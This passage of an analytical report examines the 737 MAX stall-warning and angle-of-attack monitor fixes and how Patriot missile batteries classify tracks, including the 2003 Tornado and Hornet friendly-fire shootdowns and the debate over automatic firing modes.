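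The FAA also argued that silencing the shaker was desirable but not required. Its guidance requires a way to suppress a false alert only if the alert interferes with safe flying, and the FAA had rated a false stick shaker "major", meaning that it did not interfere. An independent advisory board found no objective evidence for the more serious "hazardous" rating.

The tests make a strong case against the circuit breaker, but the "major" rating is less well supported. The FAA based it on simulator tests by its own and Boeing's pilots, the four airline crews, and the record of the previous 737. Boeing had wrongly given the same rating to unintended MCAS operation. The FAA could reply that the stabilizer movement was what made the accident flights uncontrollable, and the new software had removed it. Even so, Canada and EASA had good reason to want the noise stopped, since KNKT thought it could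 have kept the Lion Air crew from hearing the trim wheel.

Transport Canada (2021) lifted its ban on 20 January 2021 after more than 15,000 hours of review. A week later EASA issued its own directive, *AD 2021-0039* (2021), in place of the FAA's. Both authorities let pilots silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breakers, a step the FAA's procedure did not include.

### The third source of angle data

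EASA cleared the MAX without a third source of angle-of-attack data but obtained a promise of further work from Boeing. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes the agency as saying that Boeing made this commitment "at our insistence". Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* stresses that the regulator did not consider the improvement necessary for a safe return to service.

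The resulting enhanced angle-of-attack system has no third vane, although news reports often call it a third source. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), five software monitors check whether each of the two existing vanes behaves as it should in a given phase of flight. At take-off, for instance, a vane's reading should briefly swing to a high value as the nose rises, then settle near zero once the aircraft has gained speed. If the reading jumps to a very high value and the vane loses its heating current, a bird has probably struck it.

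If a vane fails one of these checks, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, which keeps the false angle out of the airspeed and altitude calculations. An AOA FAIL message shows the pilots which side is faulty, something a comparison of two sensors cannot determine. The faults on both accident flights resemble Boeing's examples. The Lion Air sensor's reading stayed too high after take-off, and the Ethiopian sensor's reading jumped as its heater failed.

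With a third physical sensor, a computer could outvote one wrong reading even if the fault followed no known pattern. The monitors detect only the fault patterns their designers thought of, but they can catch two vanes failing in the same way, which a vote could not.

Boeing tested the system by inserting faults during flights. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is good evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure 737s have already had, but weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds. Boeing has also added a switch that lets pilots turn off the stick shaker without using the circuit breakers if a fault gets past the monitors.

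### Certification and retrofit in 2026

In December 2022, Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from the newer alerting rules and, in exchange, made these two improvements compulsory at Boeing's expense. FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out the deadlines. Starting one year after the MAX 10 is certified, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX unless its design includes both the enhanced angle system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Starting three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX without both.

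The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring a redesigned engine anti-ice system and updates to the flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA (2026)). That certification did not start the deadlines. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, after nearly 1,000 test flights. The MAX 10 is the first version with the enhanced angle system. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 certification act, although the act's alerting rule did not apply to it. Boeing expected to start deliveries within months.

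New aircraft must therefore comply from October 2027 and the whole MAX fleet from October 2029. Boeing began installing the wiring on its production line well before certification, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*. Aircraft already in service will take longer. The FAA's December 2025 notice *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* told airlines to expect instructions for fitting the hardware only after the MAX 10 is approved.

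## How Patriot classifies a radar track and fires

In the original MCAS, a single reading passed through one computer to one motor. In a Patriot battery, the path from radar to launcher includes a computer that labels every track, a small crew, and usually a battalion headquarters. The mode the crew has selected determines whether anyone has to act before a missile launches.

### Crew posts at the battery and the battalion

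A battery has one radar and up to eight launchers. During an air battle, the only part of it with people inside is the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter that contains the battery's main computer and two display consoles. According to the U.S. Army field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), up to six batteries make up the fighting part of a battalion. The battalion runs the air battle from a similar shelter, the information and coordination central. That shelter has no radar, so its crew see only what the batteries and other units send them.

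The posts below come from the manual, the Washington think tank CSIS's profile *Patriot*, and the U.S. Army's later handbook *Patriot Air Defense System*.

| Post | What this person sees | What this person does |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical control officer (battery) | Tracks in the battery's sector and the queue of targets | Approves targets, checks the rules of engagement and guards against firing on friendly aircraft |
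| Tactical control assistant (battery) | The same, on the other console | Gives the launch command |
| Communications operator (battery) | The state of the radio links | Keeps contact with the battalion and other batteries |
| Tactical director (battalion) | Tracks from all the batteries and a panel with each battery's status | Settles identities with the brigade over one voice circuit |
| Tactical director assistant (battalion) | The same | Handles engagements with the brigade over another circuit and can order a battery to engage |

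At both levels, one person concentrates on identifying tracks and another on firing. This gives someone a chance to object before a launch, but both people depend on labels from the same computer.

The battalion's picture can also differ from the battery's. According to the U.S. Army's 1987 manual, if a battery narrowed its search, the battalion received an alert, but its map still showed the full sector. The Defense Science Board found that in 2003 air defence systems did not routinely share and match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its connection to its own battalion was weak.

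### From echo to label

The crew point the battery's radar towards the greatest expected threat, and it sweeps its beam across that sector electronically, without rotating. Once the echoes from an object form a stable track, the battery reports it to the battalion, whose computer checks whether another battery, a neighbouring battalion or the brigade is already following the same object. If one is, the computer sends back the object's recorded identity and history. A friendly aircraft that one battery has identified can therefore appear on the next battery's screen already identified. A battery without a working link to the battalion has to identify the aircraft itself.

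The computer then classifies the object and works out which side it belongs to, a separate task that the Army calls identification. According to Bode and Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of automation in air defence, classification uses the object's speed, height and angle of descent, where its track began, and whether it follows the airspace control orders, which set routes and heights for friendly aircraft. The exact limits and weights are secret.

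Each class covers a range of possible flight paths, because missiles of the same kind do not all fly alike. Bode and Watts describe a trade-off in setting that range. If engineers define a missile too precisely, the system will fail to recognize one that flies slightly slower or arrives at a different angle. To use invented figures, suppose the best-known anti-radiation missiles dive at 30 to 50 degrees. A rule with those limits would exclude a rarer type that dives at 20. Lowering the minimum to 10 degrees would include it, but would also include some military aircraft descending steeply to land. Adding more features to the rule helps only if aircraft and missiles differ in those features.

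The 1987 manual lists six identification labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The crew can assign them by hand or let the computer do it, and this setting is separate from the firing mode. The computer applies criteria and weights that soldiers have entered beforehand, so people make some of the most important decisions about a launch before the track exists. Soldiers normally enter this data at the battalion, which then sends it to all six batteries, so an error in the criteria can reach them all at once.

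### Challenge and reply

The battery's radar sends an IFF challenge, and the aircraft's reply is the most direct evidence of which side it is on. In the unencrypted Mode 1, the reply is a short code that an enemy could learn and send. In the encrypted Mode 4, only a transponder loaded with the right key can reply correctly, but a wrong key on either side produces the same silence as a broken transponder. Mode 1 could then act as a backup only if the battery had the current codes.

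A track's failure to reply is weak evidence that it is a missile if friendly aircraft often fail to reply too. A missile never replies, so if a fraction *f* of friendly aircraft also fail to, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 1/*f*. With one failure in a hundred, the odds rise a hundredfold, but with one in ten they rise only tenfold. If a battery tracks a thousand friendly aircraft for every missile, a tenfold increase still leaves the odds at a hundred to one that a silent track is a friendly aircraft. The rest of the evidence has to come from how the object flies, which is also weak evidence if the limits for a missile are broad.

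Mode 4 performed very poorly in 2003, which did not surprise the Defense Science Board because many exercises had already revealed the problem. The Board was puzzled that such a well-known fault had never attracted enough support for a lasting repair. It recommended finding and fixing the fault, and also giving returning aircraft safe corridors to fly through. Crews can check whether an aircraft is in a corridor even when its transponder does not reply.

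Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode, has since replaced Mode 4. It was in development when the Board received a briefing on it in February 2004. According to CSIS, an upgrade that began reaching units in 2019 improved the IFF equipment in Patriot's control stations. More reliable equipment lowers *f*, which makes a missing reply more informative, but a transponder without power cannot reply in any mode.

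### From hostile track to launch and abort

The computer ranks the tracks it classifies as eligible targets by the threat each poses to the battery, the battalion or the place they are defending. This ranked list, called the to-be-engaged queue, appears on both consoles.

A crew still needs permission to fire on a track in the queue. Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force, as Hawley explains, and permission normally comes from there. In 2003, however, a crew could fire in self-defence without asking anyone outside the battery if it believed an anti-radiation missile was homing in on its radar. A wrong label could therefore remove an outside check when the crew most needed one.

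After the launch command, the computer selects a launcher, loads the interceptor with guidance data and starts an automatic countdown. The radar then picks up the interceptor and steers it towards the target. In the final approach, the older interceptor, PAC-2, detects radar energy bouncing off the target and relays its measurements to the ground computer, which works out the steering commands. A fuse sets off the warhead near the target. The newer PAC-3 uses its own radar in the final approach and destroys the target by hitting it. Because PAC-3 has this radar, Hawley could suggest that an interceptor fired at a false track had found the Hornet by itself.

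The crew can still abort the interceptor in flight. One method in the 1987 manual is a console switch that shuts down the radar. The switch destroys any of the battery's missiles in the air, but it also stops all searching, tracking and IFF challenges, leaving the battery unable to detect other threats. Crews can also use it against a suspected anti-radiation missile, because it removes the signal the missile is homing in on. The manual also calls for decoys 400 to 600 metres to one side of the radar. Firing was thus not the only possible defence against this kind of missile.

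### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

The process is the same in both modes up to the queue. In semi-automatic mode, the tactical control assistant selects a target, normally the one at the top, and presses a switch to engage it. Each target needs a separate command. If the order comes from the battalion, the assistant there presses a similar switch, which alerts the battery. The battery's assistant must then acknowledge the alert and press the engage switch too, so two people in different places must act before a missile launches.

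In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue by itself. If it cannot engage the first target immediately, it may go on to the next. The crew mainly monitor the process, but they can still engage other targets manually. The battalion can also engage targets automatically through a battery if the battery is in automatic mode and under centralized control, meaning that the battalion directs its fire.

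CSIS's description of Patriot as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person, is accurate only for semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, according to the U.S. Army's manual, the system both selects and engages targets. Bode and Watts call the operator's remaining role a veto and note that there may be only a few seconds to use it.

### An automatic mode adapted from Safeguard

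Hawley began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, before the Army fielded it. He found its semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, the air defence system that preceded it. Automatic mode was so different that he asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where its logic had come from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, a US system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles and briefly in service in the 1970s.

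Safeguard's operators did little more than authorize it to begin, after which the computer controlled the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for its purpose. It was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no friendly aircraft and letting a warhead through would have been disastrous. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft and many kinds of threat, so its computer has far more opportunities to misclassify an object.

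Some people in the Army nevertheless wanted automatic mode to be the normal way of using Patriot. Hawley took part in a series of studies that lasted until the first units received the system in January 1984. Early results suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft and other conventional air threats. He calls its logic "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. According to Hawley, the first guidance to units was not to use automatic mode. The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. By 1987, the manual described both modes and left the choice to each unit's standing procedures, which could still have banned automatic mode.

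Patriot was originally designed to shoot down aircraft, but from 1988 new software, and later a new warhead and fuse, let it engage short-range ballistic missiles as well. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, which convinced the Army that the mode worked. Hawley says that this confidence turned into complacency and that the Army came to rely on the mode too much.

The evidence for that confidence was disputed. Official figures credited Patriot with destroying 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, but Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the success rate below 9 percent. CSIS judges the later studies inconclusive. Even a perfect record against Scuds would have shown little about whether automatic mode was safe for friendly aircraft, and Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991 caused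 by wrong classification or identification.

Hawley wrote his history as a critic who believes that events proved him right, and parts of it rely on his memory of conversations. But he had already made his main argument in a 1992 working paper, 11 years before the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board, which had no personal history with the system, also found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war.

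### All or nothing, or too slow

Hawley mainly criticizes automatic mode for being "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where an operator can influence the process without taking it over completely. People can know things that the radar cannot measure, such as a change in the flight plan or a report of aircraft returning to base. In semi-automatic mode, the crew can consider such information before they fire, but in automatic mode it makes no difference unless someone notices the problem and intervenes in time.

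Hawley's "all-or-none" description is somewhat too strong for the system as a whole, but fair for the last minute before a launch. According to the 1987 manual, crews could reduce the area they searched, assign identities by hand, engage a target out of turn or change the firing mode. But few of these controls helped with a single doubtful track. Searching a smaller area or switching modes affected every target, and the classification criteria were set before the battle started. Changing one track's identity by hand was the most precise control, but it helped only if the operator already suspected that the label was wrong.

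In 2003, commanders tried to make up for the lack of such controls by keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode. The computer could then prepare an engagement but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This gave people a chance to check the target again, but the control was crude because the order to make the launchers ready also allowed the system to fire automatically.

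The strongest argument for automatic mode is the speed of ballistic missiles. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) calls them perhaps the most alarming air threat in regional wars, and defines the short-range type as one that flies 200 kilometres or less. If we ignore air resistance and the time the rocket burns, a missile launched at 45 degrees takes √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to travel a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, or about 200 seconds for 200 kilometres. The crew loses much of that time while the radar detects the missile and the interceptor flies to it. By the end of its flight, the missile is travelling at about 1.4 kilometres a second, so it comes about 14 kilometres closer during a ten-second discussion.

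The problem is worse when several missiles arrive at once. Patriot can reportedly track up to 100 targets and guide up to nine interceptors at a time, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021). A crew that had to select and approve every target could use only part of that capacity. Despite his criticism, Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation too much can also cause a failure by holding it back when it needs to act quickly.

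The 2003 war supports only part of this argument. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. But the Defense Science Board thought such an automatic system was needed for heavy attacks, and nine engagements in 30 days were far lighter than that. Crews still had little time to respond to each missile, which was a reason to automate, but they were seldom at risk of having more targets than they could handle.

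One compromise is to fire automatically at ballistic missiles and let the crew decide whether to fire at anything else. Hawley says that the batteries involved in the Hornet shootdown were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that the Army could already limit automatic firing in this way. This limit does not protect an aircraft if the computer mistakes it for a ballistic missile or if interference creates a false missile track nearby.

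## The Tornado and Hornet shootdowns step by step

### The Tornado's return to Kuwait

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of RAF aircraft returning from a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. Both crewmen died instantly, and neither had started to eject. It was 23:48 on 22 March 2003 in London and 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, so some accounts give the later date.

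The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. The battery challenged the track by IFF and received no reply, and the crew fired.

The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry lists eight contributory factors without ranking them. The first in causal order is that the battery's computer used overly broad criteria for identifying missiles. An anti-radiation missile loses height as it approaches a radar, and so does an aircraft descending toward the battery.

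ZG710 descended correctly, following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. An early press report, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said the Tornado re-entered Kuwait outside the zone cleared for friendly aircraft, but the British board's finding is more reliable because the board had the aircraft's data recorder. The board instead criticised the procedures. The aircraft might have taken a different route if the people who wrote them had considered where the Patriot batteries stood and which way their missiles pointed.

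The chain of command may explain this oversight. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Patriot units. Both headquarters had liaison staff, but the board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

### The IFF fault

The ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British air defence unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any IFF challenge during the mission, so the equipment may have failed long before the aircraft reached the battery.

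The board thought a power supply failure was the most likely cause, because some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. It rejected the suggestion in early news stories that the crew never switched the equipment on. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times and had not turned the system off, deliberately or by accident.

Crews had a procedure for returning with a failed IFF, but they could use it only if they knew about the failure. The board also found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry wanted every aircraft to exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and he wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

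The battery could send Mode 4 challenges throughout, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board concluded that this omission made the accident more likely. That is true if only the encrypted part of the Tornado's equipment had failed. But if the whole transponder had lost power, as the board's preferred explanation suggests, it would not have answered in Mode 1 either, so loading the codes would have made no difference on this flight.

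### A battery without its communications equipment

The battery was operating autonomously, which here means apart from its battalion and does not refer to automatic firing. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the poor connection might also have made it harder to obtain the Mode 1 codes.

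The crew therefore lacked the wider air picture. According to The Cove, the other Tornado in the pair had a working IFF. If the crew had seen a friendly aircraft flying with the unidentified object on a published route, they would have had good reason to doubt the missile symbol. The board thought better information would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

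### The self-defence rules

The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles. The Cove reports that the battery was under a "weapons tight" order, which allowed it to fire only on targets identified as hostile. The order gave the Tornado little protection because the computer's label counted as the identification. The rules for self-defence let the crew fire without asking anyone else. The board found these rules "not robust enough", and Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, repeated the finding to Parliament.

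Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, argued more broadly in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that Patriot needed much more restrictive rules if it could not distinguish an aircraft from a missile. The coalition controlled the sky, so almost any aircraft in it was American or British. His point is especially strong for anti-radiation missiles, because aircraft usually carry them and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. But the Patriot crew fired on the third day of the invasion and could not yet know that no Iraqi aircraft would fly.

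McCarthy's MIT thesis on the Tornado case, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), starts from the view that serious accidents can happen without any component failing. The Tornado shootdown comes close to being an example, because the aircraft's IFF was the only equipment the board found to have broken. The computer applied its criteria correctly, the pilot flew the published descent and the Patriot crew followed their rules. Repairing the IFF would have saved this aircraft, but another aircraft with a silent transponder would have faced the same danger.

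### How long the crew had

Published accounts give three very different times:

| Account | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence (2004) | The crew's decision whether to engage | About 1 minute |
| The Cove | From classification as a missile to the Tornado's destruction | 3 minutes |
| Hawley (2007) | The "engagement decision time line" | Less than 10 seconds |

The British and Australian figures are compatible because the longer interval includes the interceptor's flight and perhaps some time before the crew began to decide. Hawley's figure conflicts with the British one if both refer to the time available. He gives it in passing, as an example of how fast crews must respond to ballistic missiles, although he says in the same report that the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile. He might have meant the time the crew took, or only the last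 step before firing.

One minute is the better estimate of the time available, because the British board had witness statements from both countries and was examining this particular decision. Hawley's project team had read the American inquiry reports, so his number may have a basis, but he does not say what it is.

The board also found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. As the Tornado continued its approach, its flight path would have changed, and the computer would probably have stopped classifying it as a missile. But the crew's training inclined them to fire early.

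If the missile was real, it could have destroyed the radar and killed the people near it while the crew waited. The crew could not know that the label was about to change. They could have switched off the radar instead, but that would have left the troops they were protecting without cover. Given what was on their screen, the decision to fire is understandable. The board's finding is a stronger criticism of the firing doctrine than of the crew, because the doctrine gave them no reason to use the minute they had.

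### Which mode the battery was in

The British summary does not name the battery's firing mode, but descriptions of the crew's role fit semi-automatic mode. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew "launched the missile" and had time to decide whether to engage. According to The Cove, the tactical control officer had the authority to fire and depended entirely on the system's recommendation.

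In his 2017 account, Hawley states outright that the batteries were in automatic mode when the Hornet was shot down. He only suggests this for the Tornado, by tracing both shootdowns to the Army's habit of using automatic mode and saying that batteries could "remain" in it after the Tornado's loss.

The accounts agree if the battery that shot down the Tornado was in the mode Hawley describes for the Hornet, in which the system fired automatically at ballistic missiles. Because the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, the crew might still have had to order the launch. There is good evidence that people launched the missile, but the mode is only an inference because the position of the mode switch has not been established.

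The American investigators agreed with the British that the crew had followed the rules. They found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

The following day, 24 March Kuwaiti time, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 flying about 30 miles south of Najaf, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The American pilot fired an AGM-88, a real anti-radiation missile, which damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

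Government Executive reported that the crew had left the Patriot in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system had mistaken the F-16 for an enemy. If so, nobody was at the console to correct the mistake. The magazine gives no source for its account. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) confirms that the F-16 fired on the battery and there were no casualties, but does not describe what the battery was doing beforehand.

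The pilot also had incomplete information. A radar lock can come before a launch, but a pilot cannot tell from the signal whose radar it is or whether anyone intends to fire. The shot may have prevented another shootdown, though no public account establishes that the battery was about to launch.

Government Executive also obtained an Army briefing on the lessons of the war's friendly-fire incidents. The briefing recommended running Patriot manually, which addresses what reportedly happened with the F-16. It also recommended making every effort to avoid "autonomous fire units", which are batteries disconnected from their battalions, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

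### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before a launch. According to Hawley, they then began keeping launchers on standby while the batteries stayed in automatic mode.

What the system does with a track it has labelled a ballistic missile then depends on both settings:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator orders it |
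| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

With launchers on standby, the two modes produce the same result, so a person could easily forget which one a battery was in. The results differ only when someone orders the launchers to ready.

Commanders could have had their second look by switching to semi-automatic mode and leaving the launchers ready. An operator would then have had to order each engagement separately, which might have been too slow against several missiles at once. But the standby arrangement also required a human order before the first launch, which reduced the speed advantage that justified automatic mode.

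### The Hornet over Karbala

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Patriot batteries in the area were protecting the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced towards Baghdad.

The US Central Command released a summary of its investigation 20 months later. The Washington Post reported that, according to the summary, one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and made the same mistake, concluding that the missile was aimed at it and the troops it was defending. Each report made the other units more confident. According to the Post, the centre then ordered two launches.

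White saw the launches as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment and tried to evade the missiles, his father said. They destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds.

Riggs (2004) described the event in *Blue On Blue* ten months before the official summary. He was a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion involved but left before the shootdown, so his account of that night depends on unnamed sources. They told him that the radar had displayed the aircraft as a highly convincing ballistic missile, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo Battery's position, and that Echo Battery fired. The symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile.

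According to these sources, an officer in the command centre ordered Echo Battery to bring up its launchers, which triggered an automatic launch of two missiles. The crew could have called up a display of the target's speed, which would have shown whether it was flying like a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

Hawley's 2017 account is similar but begins with the false missile track, which he attributes to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker then found the Hornet.

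### Whether anyone ordered the launch

Hawley and the Post disagree about what the command centre ordered. If it ordered two launches, people chose to fire on a target they had misidentified. If it only ordered the launchers to be made ready, the computer started a launch that nobody had intended at that moment.

A longer quotation from Central Command's summary brings the Post's account closer to Hawley's. It appears in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story. The quotation says the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles launched. This matches the order Hawley describes but does not identify who or what triggered the launch. The Post may have shortened the wording. The quotation also says somebody broke the procedures for obtaining launch status, but Central Command did not explain how.

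US commanders responded to the shootdown by barring crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. This response also suggests that the launch was automatic.

This evidence is not conclusive, because the unofficial copy may not reproduce the original exactly, and Riggs's sources and Hawley may have heard the same version within the Army. Still, an automatic launch after an order to make ready is the best-supported explanation. It is consistent with Central Command's finding that the staff believed the missile was real, since they may well have intended to fire a few seconds later, once they had checked.

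### A misread aircraft or a false track

The accounts also conflict over what the radars had detected. Central Command concluded that it was White's aircraft, but in Hawley's later version it was a separate false track.

Some details from Riggs's sources support the false-track explanation. The computer worked out a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position, so its data must have looked like a ballistic arc. It is hard to see how accurate measurements of a fighter cruising towards its ship could have looked like one.

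Another detail fits Central Command's version better. The command centre's screen showed a ballistic missile and a second, unknown object. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery then saw the other Hornet's symbol change from unknown to ballistic missile. It seems that each aircraft had one symbol and the computer was changing the labels. If the missile had been a separate false track, the screen would perhaps have shown White's aircraft as well.

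The battalion's electronic data recorders were not working, according to Riggs, so investigators could not replay what the radars had received. This may be why Central Command never explained the misidentification. It also means nobody outside the Army can check Hawley's explanation against recorded data.

### Postol's explanation of the false missiles

Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist known for disputing Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War, suggested in 2004 how interference could produce such a track. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, he considers two Patriot radars that operate in the same mode and illuminate the same aircraft.

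A radar calculates range from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. The pulse travels at the speed of light, *c*, and covers the distance twice, so a delay *t* corresponds to a range of *ct*/2. Pulses from the second radar also bounce off the aircraft, and some reach the first radar. If the first radar treats one of them as an echo of its own pulse, it registers a second object in the same direction but at the wrong range. In Postol's example, the stray pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the real echo. The false object, or ghost, appears 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft, since 300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s ÷ 2 = 15 km.

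The ghost also appears higher than the aircraft because the radar is looking upwards. If the aircraft is 10 kilometres high at a range of 20 kilometres, a ghost at a range of 35 kilometres along the same line appears 17.5 kilometres high, well above a fighter's usual altitude. A changing delay also changes the ghost's apparent speed. If the delay shrinks by five millionths of a second every second, the ghost seems to approach 750 metres a second faster than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft heights and distances between radars, a ghost would match the height, speed and rate of descent of Iraq's short-range missiles.

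According to MIT Technology Review, Postol thought that the system might match a false target with a real aircraft nearby. The crew would then see one missile symbol where there was both a false echo and a Hornet. This could reconcile Central Command's account, that operators mistook an aircraft for a missile, with Hawley's, that interference had created the false missile.

The theory also makes the interceptor's behaviour less of a coincidence. A ghost lies directly behind the aircraft that produces it, as seen from the radar, so an interceptor launched towards the ghost from near the radar would fly in roughly the aircraft's direction, although it would steer for a predicted meeting point rather than fly straight.

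Interference would also weaken the confirmation that convinced the crews. Reports of the same missile from two batteries are strong evidence if their errors are independent. But if each radar was creating false echoes for the other, this interference could have caused both reports. The command centre's own designation added little evidence if it depended on the batteries' data.

Postol called his argument an informed guess, and he had to estimate the batteries' positions. He showed that the geometry could produce a convincing ghost, but he did not show that Patriot's receiver would accept another radar's pulses or that this happened on 2 April. The theory is also not needed to explain the Tornado shootdown, because the aircraft's real descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

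### What official sources confirm

Riggs saw false missile tracks in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, soldiers were watching an apparent ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Commanders said they had never seen such tracks before deploying to Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce them for practice. Both observations are consistent with a fault that appears only when several radars work close together, but they do not prove it.

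Army documents confirm that unexplained tracks appeared and that warnings about them did not spread. According to an internal lessons report that Riggs quotes, a battery in Jordan had seen false enemy missiles before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Douglas's Army information paper, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), records more generally that Patriot sites in the region did not share information about "anomalies". It also notes that units had planned "on the fly" how to work alongside other Patriot battalions, and that soldiers knew little about the data tables that set up the system or how those tables affected the air battle.

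Patriot had reacted to false targets before. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* describes incidents on 18 January 1991, during the Gulf War, when batteries fired at missiles that were not there. One battery was credited with the first interception of a Scud, and most reports did not correct the mistake until after the war. Patriot had also mislabeled real aircraft. It targeted friendly aircraft twice in an exercise in March 2000 and made simulated engagements of friendly forces in another in April 2002, as a military spokesperson confirmed to the Arms Control Association (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

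Official confirmation is weakest on the cause. The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that new software would improve how Patriot identifies, classifies and correlates airborne objects. Correlation means deciding which radar reports belong to the same object, so the change is consistent with Postol's theory. But the same software could also reduce ordinary misclassification, and the Army did not mention interference or false tracks. Hawley, an Army scientist whose project had access to the inquiry reports, is the closest to an official source for interference, but he was giving his own view.

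### The dispute over discipline

Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the Hornet shootdown. Hawley, however, says that an Army board of inquiry had recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the interceptors.

Both statements can be true, since a board only makes recommendations. General John Abizaid, who led Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and the reviewers may have rejected the reprimand. The command's spokeswoman said she did not know the review's outcome.

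Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and the board's reasoning clearly showed hindsight bias. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubted they knew at the time that they had hit an aircraft.

The best argument for the board comes from Alpha Battery. According to Riggs, its officers had orders to fire on the other Hornet but waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. So the information needed to recognise the error was available somewhere in the system. But Alpha was much farther from the supposed missile and had more time. If White's father was right that the interceptors took less than ten seconds, the tactical director had only that long to notice an unexpected launch, check the target's speed and order an abort.

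That is too much to expect of someone who had just heard two batteries report the same missile. The order is easier to criticise, because the director should have known what the order would do in automatic mode. But commanders had created the standby arrangement within the previous ten days, and it depended on the director remembering a setting in someone else's control station. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want anyone punished.

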